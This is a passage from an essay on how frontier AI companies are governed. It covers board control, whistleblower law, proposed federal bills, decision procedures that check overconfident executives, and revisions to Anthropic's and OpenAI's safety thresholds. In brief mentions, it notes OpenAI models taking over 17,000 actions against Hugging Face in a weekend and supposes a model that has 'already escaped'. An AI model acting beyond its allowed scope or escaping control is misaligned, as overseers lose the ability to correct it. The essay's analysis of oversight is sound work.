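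Nearly all the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Delaware gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors who don't, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kolter was the only such director until September 2026, when the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board and became a non-voting observer at the company. Christiano adds technical knowledge as well as independence. But two other new directors run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers, which Not For Private Gain sees as a possible conflict of interest.

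The foundation also owns about a quarter of the company, a holding worth close to $200 billion that it intends to spend on charity. Halting a launch could shrink that budget. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who sit on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, no longer run the company, but they held just over half the votes in its parent, Alphabet, at the end of 2024, according to Alphabet's annual report. Together they could replace the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who can overrule Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis therefore has more people above him than Altman or Amodei does, though those people have a duty to shareholders rather than to a safety mission. Google DeepMind's safety councils consist of its own staff. In 2019,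 Google appointed an outside advisory council on AI ethics, then dissolved it about a week later after employees objected to one of its members.

According to Webull, Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta, so he can decide every election of directors. Meta's Oversight Board rules on the company's decisions to remove posts or leave them up, not on its model releases. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, gives its chief executive, Elon Musk, extra voting power through a special class of shares.

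| Company | Who chooses the directors | Safety body | Can that body stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trust elects four of seven; founders' share decides three | Safety and risk committee of the board | The full board could, but no published rule requires anyone to ask it |
| OpenAI | The nonprofit foundation | Safety and Security Committee of the foundation | Yes, explicitly |
| Google | Page and Brin, if they vote together | Internal staff councils | Not against the wishes of senior management |
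| Meta | Zuckerberg | No independent body known to cover model releases | No |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Shareholders, with extra votes for Musk | No independent body known | No |

### Do independent boards restrain chief executives?

Independent directors don't reliably make companies more successful. In *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (2002), Sanjai Bhagat and Bernard Black studied more than 900 large American companies and found no sign that those with more independent boards did better. Struggling companies tended to add independent directors, but this didn't seem to help.

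Average performance, though, is a poor test of whether boards restrain the leaders who most need it. *Restraining Overconfident CEOs through Improved Governance* (2015), by Suman Banerjee, Mark Humphery-Jenner and Vikram Nanda, examines how overconfident chief executives responded to a change in the rules. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the stock exchanges required most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Overconfident chief executives then invested less, took less risk and made better acquisitions. These changes did not appear at companies that had already met the new requirements, which suggests that the independent directors caused them. But the reforms also tightened financial reporting, which may explain part of the effect.

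Outside directors seem to help only if they can find out what is going on at the company. Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas found in *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010) that adding outside directors improved performance at companies that outsiders could easily understand and worsened it at companies that they could not. A frontier AI company is probably among the hardest to understand, because even its own researchers can't fully explain how its models work. Giving overseers expert staff therefore seems at least as important as making them formally independent.

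Who picked the directors matters too. In *Co-opted Boards* (2014), Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen called directors "co-opted" if they joined after the chief executive took office. Boards with more co-opted directors were less likely to dismiss the chief executive for poor results, even if those directors were formally independent. Every Anthropic director would count as co-opted, because Amodei has led the company since it began. The measure fits Anthropic badly because the trust chose some of those directors, though Stokel-Walker notes that the founders helped choose the first trustees.

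Investors may have little reason to demand stronger checks. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares, a structure that usually keeps founders in control, beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points.

### Whistleblowers and regulators

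Regulators don't owe their positions to a company's founders, but they usually know less about the company than its directors do. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, partly addresses this by protecting whistleblowers. It bars companies from retaliating against employees who assess or manage the risk of severe incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The danger must involve a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. These employees can also report violations of the law itself.

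Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with their directors at least every quarter. This gives the board a source of information other than the chief executive, but a quarter is a long time when companies release new models every few weeks. The protection doesn't cover warnings to journalists or the public, such as those Coxon and Robinson gave. It may not have covered Coxon at all, because his job was training models rather than managing their risks.

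California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, but lets them write the plan. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said the law set a low bar, since it basically requires a company to adopt a plan of its choice and be honest about it. Penalties could run into millions of dollars, which is small compared with a leading model's revenue. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked California to add rules. A company can sincerely want stricter rules and also benefit if they burden its competitors.

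Federal law may go further. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, compares three proposals in Congress, none of which had become law. All three would create a Commerce Department regulator that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, and would leave stricter state laws in force.

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
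- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models harm others in ways they did not intend. Most of it would take 18 months to start.

If a regulator can only block a model, the company can release it unless officials act in time. Requiring approval makes the company wait for their decision. Evaluators inside the company would address the lack of information more directly, since they could see test results before an executive summarised them. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as accepting such evaluators now, but accepting other limits only if the whole industry adopts them.

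### The case against overseers

In June, Fortune (2026) described a paper arguing that overseers appointed to guard a company's mission have hurt both investors and the mission. Its main cautionary example is OpenAI, where the directors who thought Altman could not be trusted with safety are gone, as are many safety researchers, while Altman remains. According to the paper, the current arrangement constrains OpenAI's leaders no more than the old one did.

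The history is right, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would be safer if the old board had done nothing. The comparison with 2023 also leaves out how the powers differ. A committee that asks for a two-week delay doesn't force every employee to choose sides, and Kolter's committee has won at least two delays without a revolt. Nobody knows yet whether it could win a long delay, or one that let a rival take the lead.

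Speed is a harder problem to solve. OpenAI's models carried out more than 17,000 actions against the AI platform Hugging Face in one weekend. Part-time directors cannot supervise something that fast, so in an emergency whoever is on duty will have to decide. A board can still prepare by choosing beforehand who may shut a system down.

Overseers have power too, so if power makes people take less advice, it should also affect them. Anthropic's trustees choose one another and can renew their one-year terms indefinitely, so little stops them from becoming as sure of themselves as the people they oversee. Overseers are also not always more cautious than the chief executive, and could just as easily push a careful one to launch sooner, as investors often want. The founders' 50.1% would let them resist investors who demanded an early launch, but also keep three directors who favoured one.

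## Decision procedures that protect judgment

A board with the legal power to halt a release can be as overconfident as the chief executive it oversees, so how people reach a decision matters as well as who has the final say. Requiring a leader to explain her reasoning or get a second signature is much easier than fighting her for control of the company. Most of the evidence on these procedures comes from student experiments, aviation and hospitals.

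### Having to justify a decision

People who expect to explain a decision may notice its weaknesses beforehand. Accountability could therefore counter both the overconfidence and the selfishness that some experiments link to power. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on when accountability helps, when it changes nothing and when it makes bias worse. It concluded that people think more carefully and self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, want an accurate answer, care about how people reached it and have a legitimate reason to ask.

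These conditions are easy to break. People who have committed to a decision tend to put their effort into defending it, and people who know what their audience wants tend to agree with that audience. A chief executive who chooses a launch date and then writes a justification for a board that favours launching would probably become more certain but no more accurate.

*Do the Right Thing* tested professionals from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise either the most accurate information or whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to.

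What a leader is held accountable for also matters. In *Deescalation Strategies*, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw (1992) had students invest in a product that then did badly. Those who expected to be judged on how they made the decision put less additional money into the product than those who expected to be judged on the results. A manager who will be blamed for a loss has a reason to keep spending in the hope of reversing it.

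Results are an especially poor test of decisions that risk rare disasters. In the earlier release example, launching with a 3% risk of serious harm was a mistake, yet 97 in 100 such launches would cause no serious harm. A board that looked only at results would praise the chief executive for all 97 of those bad decisions, and she would probably become more confident each time.

Holding people accountable for results works better when feedback is frequent. In a ten-month forecasting tournament, people accountable for accuracy made better forecasts than people accountable for their methods, and the gap grew over time, though the second group shared knowledge more effectively. In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock also find blind spots in the research that favours judging people by their methods. An AI company could therefore score its leaders on frequent forecasts,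 such as whether a model will pass a test, and judge decisions about rare disasters by the reasoning behind them.

*Leader power and self-serving behavior* (Rus, van Knippenberg and van Knippenberg, 2012) found across three studies that powerful leaders acted less selfishly when they had to account for their actions. Accountability made less difference to leaders with little power. *Masters of the universe* (Pitesa and Thau, 2013) examined moral hazard, in which one person takes a risk and others bear some of the harm. Making people justify how they reached their decisions reduced selfish choices and weakened the harmful effects of power. The head of an AI company is in a similar position, but these studies measured selfishness, and a leader who sincerely underestimates a risk may not respond in the same way.

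### Dissent and imagined failure

A leader can also ask someone to play devil's advocate and argue against her plan. This is meant to counter both the leader's neglect of objections and the staff's reluctance to raise them. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared groups containing a person who sincerely disagreed with groups in which someone had been told to play devil's advocate. Sincere dissenters led the others to produce more and better solutions than devil's advocates did, even devil's advocates known to believe the position they were assigned.

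People may discount an assigned critic because her role is to object to any plan. She also has less reason than someone who actually disagrees to keep arguing once the group has answered her first point. A company could then believe its plan had survived serious criticism when nobody had tried hard to defeat it.

Assigned criticism is still better than none. Charles Schwenk's *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (1990) combined earlier experiments and found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on an expert's recommendation alone. *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 2002) tested employees and managers and found that groups whose members all preferred the same option mostly looked for information that supported it. A devil's advocate reduced this bias, but real disagreement reduced it more.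 In practice, this means finding and protecting someone who already doubts the plan, and assigning a critic only if no one does.

In a premortem, a technique popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, members of a team imagine that their plan has already failed and separately write down why. This gives everyone permission to criticise the plan. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010) reports that, among 178 students assessing a plan for a flu epidemic, the premortem lowered confidence in the plan more than listing pros and cons did. The study didn't test whether the lower confidence was more accurate, and a premortem might also reduce support for a good plan.

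In *Back to the Future* (1989), Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington counted the reasons people gave for an event but did not check whether those reasons were correct. Advocates often use the study's 30% figure to say that imagining failure makes people that much better at identifying the reasons for future outcomes. In the study, treating the outcome as certain seemed to matter more than imagining it in the past.

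### Deciding as a group

Central banks usually let a committee set interest rates. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and John Morgan tested whether this improves decisions in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (2005). Princeton students managed a simulated economy alone and in groups of five. The interest rate they set affected inflation and unemployment after a delay, and random disturbances hid when the economy had really changed. In a simpler task, they had to notice when the mix of coloured balls in an electronic urn had shifted.

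Groups made better decisions than individuals in both tasks, and it made little difference whether they decided by majority or unanimously. Groups were also no slower, which Blinder and Morgan had not expected, but they measured speed by how much data people saw before acting, not by elapsed time. In an emergency, a committee may take hours longer than one person to decide, even if it needs no more evidence.

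In *Leadership in Groups* (2008), Blinder and Morgan appointed leaders for some groups of students and found that those groups did no better than groups without leaders. The students shared the same goal and information, and no one controlled anyone else's salary. When everyone on an executive committee waits to hear the founder's opinion, the decision is closer to one person's than to a group's.

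Asking people to write down their estimates before they talk helps keep their errors independent. *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (Lorenz et al., 2011) describes an experiment in which 144 students answered factual questions several times. When students could see one another's answers, their estimates became more alike and they grew more confident, but the group did not become more accurate. Estimates written separately will still share an error if everyone relies on the same faulty safety test.

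### Requiring two people to approve

A two-person rule stops anyone from taking a dangerous action alone, so it guards against haste and deliberate misuse. Its value depends on how independent the two people are. If each reviewer misses a serious flaw 20% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss it only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If one trusts the other's work without checking it, the figure stays at 20%.

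Second checks in hospitals easily lose their independence. In *Associations Between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors* (2021), Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses give children more than 5,000 doses of medicine. Nurses nearly always made the required second check, but the second nurse usually knew the first nurse's answer. Checks made this way were not associated with fewer errors than single checks.

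The rule must also cover the person at the top. American missile crews need at least two people to carry out a launch, which protects against a rogue officer. But the president can order a launch without anyone else's approval.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a set of voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, gives the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer the final decision on the company's risk reports and any resulting plans to develop or release models. The officer is a member of staff, and the policy has no procedure for resolving disagreements between the two. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models make the risk unavoidable. This is a useful safeguard because that argument can justify almost any launch. But Anthropic publishes these reports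 only every three to six months, so the rule doesn't require board approval for each release.

### How aviation trained juniors to speak up

In March 1977, a KLM captain began his take-off in fog at Tenerife without clearance. His flight engineer asked whether another aircraft was still on the runway, but the captain dismissed the question and kept going. The collision killed 583 people. The next year, a United Airlines crew circled near Portland while the captain dealt with a landing-gear problem, and the aircraft ran out of fuel. His colleagues had mentioned the fuel but had not pressed him to land.

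Such accidents led to crew resource management, which trains crews to share information and decision-making. NASA held a workshop on it in 1979, and United introduced a programme in 1981. Captains learn to brief the crew, invite concerns and acknowledge them. Junior officers learn to raise a concern in increasingly direct steps, so that they don't have to choose between hinting politely and openly defying the captain. They might first ask about the fuel, then say that it will last only 15 minutes, then tell the captain to land now, and finally take control if the danger is immediate.

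There is fairly good evidence that crew resource management training changes behaviour. *Team Training in the Skies* (Salas et al., 2001) reviewed 58 studies and found that trainees generally liked the training, learned from it and worked together better in simulators. *Crew Resource Management Training Effectiveness* (O'Connor et al., 2008), a meta-analysis of 16 studies, found large effects on attitudes and behaviour. Neither paper established that the training prevents accidents.

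Accidents are too rare to settle that question easily. If an airline averages four serious accidents a decade, it has a 24% chance of having two or fewer in the next decade by luck alone. Aircraft and air traffic control also improved over the same period, so the long fall in accident rates doesn't show what the training contributed.

Surgery offers more frequent outcomes to study. *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (2010), by Julia Neily and colleagues, compared American veterans' hospitals that had introduced similar training with hospitals that had not yet introduced it. Deaths after surgery fell by 18% in the hospitals with the training and by 7% in the others. The hospitals were not chosen at random, so the better-organised ones may have started earlier.

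Robert Helmreich and colleagues (1999) warned in *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* that a few pilots reject the training and that its effects fade without refresher courses. A captain doesn't own the airline, and the airline can ground him if he ignores his crew. At an AI company, however, the founder may control promotions, in which case somebody else has to be able to reward an engineer who challenges her.

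### Safety thresholds set before a crisis

A company can also decide, while everyone is calm, what evidence would make it delay a model. This is meant to keep leaders from lowering the standard later because of a launch date, a rival or fatigue. In Simonson and Staw's study, students put less money into a failing product if they had set a minimum target beforehand. Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran's *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006) combined 94 tests of plans of the form "if X happens, I will do Y" and found that such plans made people more likely to reach their goals (d = 0.65). Most of those goals were personal, such as exercising, and none involved the billions of dollars an AI company might earn by abandoning its plan.

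#### How Anthropic changed its thresholds

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, tied each level of dangerous capability to required safeguards. PC Gamer quotes its statement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. The changes since then, which Anthropic lists in the current version, have gone in both directions:

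| Date | Looser | Tighter |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full assessments at least every six months instead of three; no fixed list of tests | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; staff criticise safety assessments |
| May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | – |
| February 2026 | Industry-wide safety standards become recommendations that Anthropic won't promise to meet alone | Regular risk reports; public safety goals |
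| April 2026 | – | Trust can demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| July 2026 | Fully unredacted reports go to at least 200 staff instead of all regular-clearance staff | Company must disclose that it has redacted a public report |

Among its reasons for loosening its rules, Anthropic said that assessments every three months had forced teams to test often rather than well. When it loosened a standard in May 2025, it argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from users who got around its safeguards. But it made the change eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Even if the reasoning was sound, a company that can revise a rule just before the rule takes effect is not firmly bound by it.

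Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the February 2026 rewrite the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic justified it by arguing that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Under the new version, Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in some situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Defenders of the rewrite point out that Anthropic had always said it might revise its commitments if rivals did not make similar ones, while critics say the old version read like an unconditional promise. The argument about careless rivals could be correct, but it would also appeal to a leader who wanted to continue for other reasons, and she can now use it without revising the policy.

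#### The acceleration threshold

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The company counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In the policy's example, computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined gain of 9 times (3 × 3). At twice that rate, two years of progress would happen in one, for a gain of 81 times (9 × 9).

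METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has checked how Anthropic applies this threshold. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. But METR thought the report's own evidence was inadequate, so it based its agreement partly on later evidence. The report relied on a small staff survey, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

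In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but said a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

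That review was part of a larger assessment. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October, interviewing about fifteen people and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results, which METR published on 5 November. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's main capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

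Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on its general pace of progress and its expectations of later models, not on the performance of its current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that, according to a document dated 9 November, the company's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met it. Both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

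The announcement is some evidence that Anthropic takes its threshold seriously, since it could have kept waiting for clearer figures. It also suggests that a numerical threshold leaves a lot of room for judgment. With a best estimate of 1.9 and a range of 1.5 to 2.8, a company that acts when a doubling is plausible would act now, while one that waits for near certainty would not. The company should choose between these rules before it sees the estimate, and preferably have someone else make the estimate.

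Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to pause. If Anthropic decides that a particular model meets it, the company must get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers the model, and its promises about competitors begin to apply. Outside review also has limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. METR was a well-informed audience of the kind Lerner and Tetlock recommend, but the public has to trust its account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, credits Anthropic with allowing the investigation and wants Congress to see the full report.

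#### OpenAI's framework and the proposed limits

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. In April 2025 it revised the framework, dropping persuasion from the dangers it tracked and introducing reports on whether its safeguards were good enough. It also added that it might relax those safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI's policy, like Anthropic's, therefore allows the argument about careless rivals.

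If each company relaxes its rules because of the others, a shared limit might work better. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on how far their models may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each successive limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of 10% has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives it 20% has a perplexity of 5.

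Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied four days later in *Measuring Model Capabilities for Pacing the Frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that limiting it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and which can make a model more capable without improving its text prediction. If he is right, companies could respect the limit while their models became more dangerous. It is still progress that two rivals are discussing a common measure, though neither has yet delayed a model because of it.

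### A release decision in 48 hours

Suppose at 9 a.m. on Friday, an AI company learns that criminals are exploiting a flaw in its public model. A new model would fix the flaw, but its safety tests are unfinished. The chief executive has until 9 a.m. on Sunday to decide whether to release it. As before, the release would bring a benefit of 2 units and might cause a harm of 100 units, so the company has decided in advance to hold back any model with more than a 2% risk of that harm.

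1. **Friday, 9–11 a.m.** Five people, including the chief executive, separately write down the risk and their reasons. Their estimates are 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 6%. The chief executive wrote 1%. The middle estimate is 3%, so the model stays on hold.
2. **11 a.m.–2 p.m.** The engineer who wrote 6% becomes the named dissenter, because she already believes the case she has to make. The chief executive speaks last, or leaves the room as Kennedy sometimes did in 1962. Everyone then imagines that the release has gone wrong and writes down why. The dissenter names a test that could change her mind.
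3. **Friday, 2 p.m.–Saturday, 9 a.m.** The test runs overnight. A rested team takes over at 9 p.m. with a written summary of the evidence on both sides, but without the first team's estimates.
4. **Saturday, 9 a.m.–noon.** The relief team writes its own estimates. The chief executive and a second approver, who has read the test results herself, each record a decision before seeing the other's. Either can hold the release.
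5. **By Sunday, 9 a.m.** The chief executive sends the board her reasons, whatever she decides. If the two disagree, the board has most of a day to meet.

If the true risk is 3%, releasing the model on Friday would lose 1 unit on average. Suppose that the test catches three-quarters of dangerous models and never fails a safe one. The chance that a dangerous model gets through is then 0.75%, and the chance that the model passes at all is 97.75%. If waiting costs 0.2 units, the plan is worth

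0.9775 × 2 − 0.0075 × 100 − 0.2 ≈ 1

so the test turns an average loss of 1 unit into an average gain of 1. A model that passes has a remaining risk of about 0.8%, well below the limit.

Requiring a second approver also makes it more likely that a safe model will be rejected. If two approvers judge independently and each would wrongly approve a dangerous model 30% of the time, both would do so only 9% of the time. But if each would wrongly reject a safe model 20% of the time, at least one would do so 36% of the time (1 − 0.8²). The rule therefore suits decisions where a mistaken release is much worse than a mistaken delay. Here a delay also lets the criminals continue, so the company should restrict or shut down the old model in the meantime if it can.

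The relief team is there because people who have been awake all night tend to stick with plans that have stopped working. Evidence from hospitals on long shifts is mixed. Christopher Landrigan and colleagues found that junior doctors made 36% more serious errors on a schedule with shifts of 24 hours or more (*Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors in Intensive Care Units*, 2004). In a larger trial in 2020, Landrigan's team found more errors without the long shifts, apparently because each doctor had to look after more patients. A relief team therefore needs enough people, and it also needs a good handover. Amy Starmer and colleagues found that errors fell by 23% after nine hospitals introduced structured handovers (*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, 2014).

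Nobody has tested this whole sequence on executives. It would be too slow if the model had already escaped, and it would fail if the chief executive could replace the second approver on Saturday morning. A company could at least rehearse it and check how often the dissenter's test or the relief team changes the decision.

### Matching checks to effects

Each procedure below is rated for use by the head of an AI company, so one that worked well with students or pilots gets a lower rating if nobody has tried it with people who have that much power.

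| Effect | Check | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Explaining one's reasoning to an informed audience whose views are unknown | Many experiments; it can backfire after a decision | Moderate |
| Selfish use of power | Accountability for how one decides | Experiments on people given power | Moderate |
| Ignoring objections | A sincere dissenter | Group experiments, some with managers | Moderate |
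| Optimism about a plan | Imagining that it has failed | Lowers confidence; effect on accuracy unknown | Low |
| One person's errors | Independent estimates, then a group decision | Student experiments with equal members | Moderate |
| Haste or misuse | A second approver | Little benefit in hospitals when checks weren't independent | Low |
| Silence among junior staff | Training like that of airline crews | Good for behaviour, unclear for accidents | Moderate |
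| Lowering standards under pressure | Thresholds set in advance | Helps individuals; companies have revised theirs | Low |
| Exhaustion | A rested relief team with a structured handover | Hospital studies, with conflicting results on shifts | Low to moderate |
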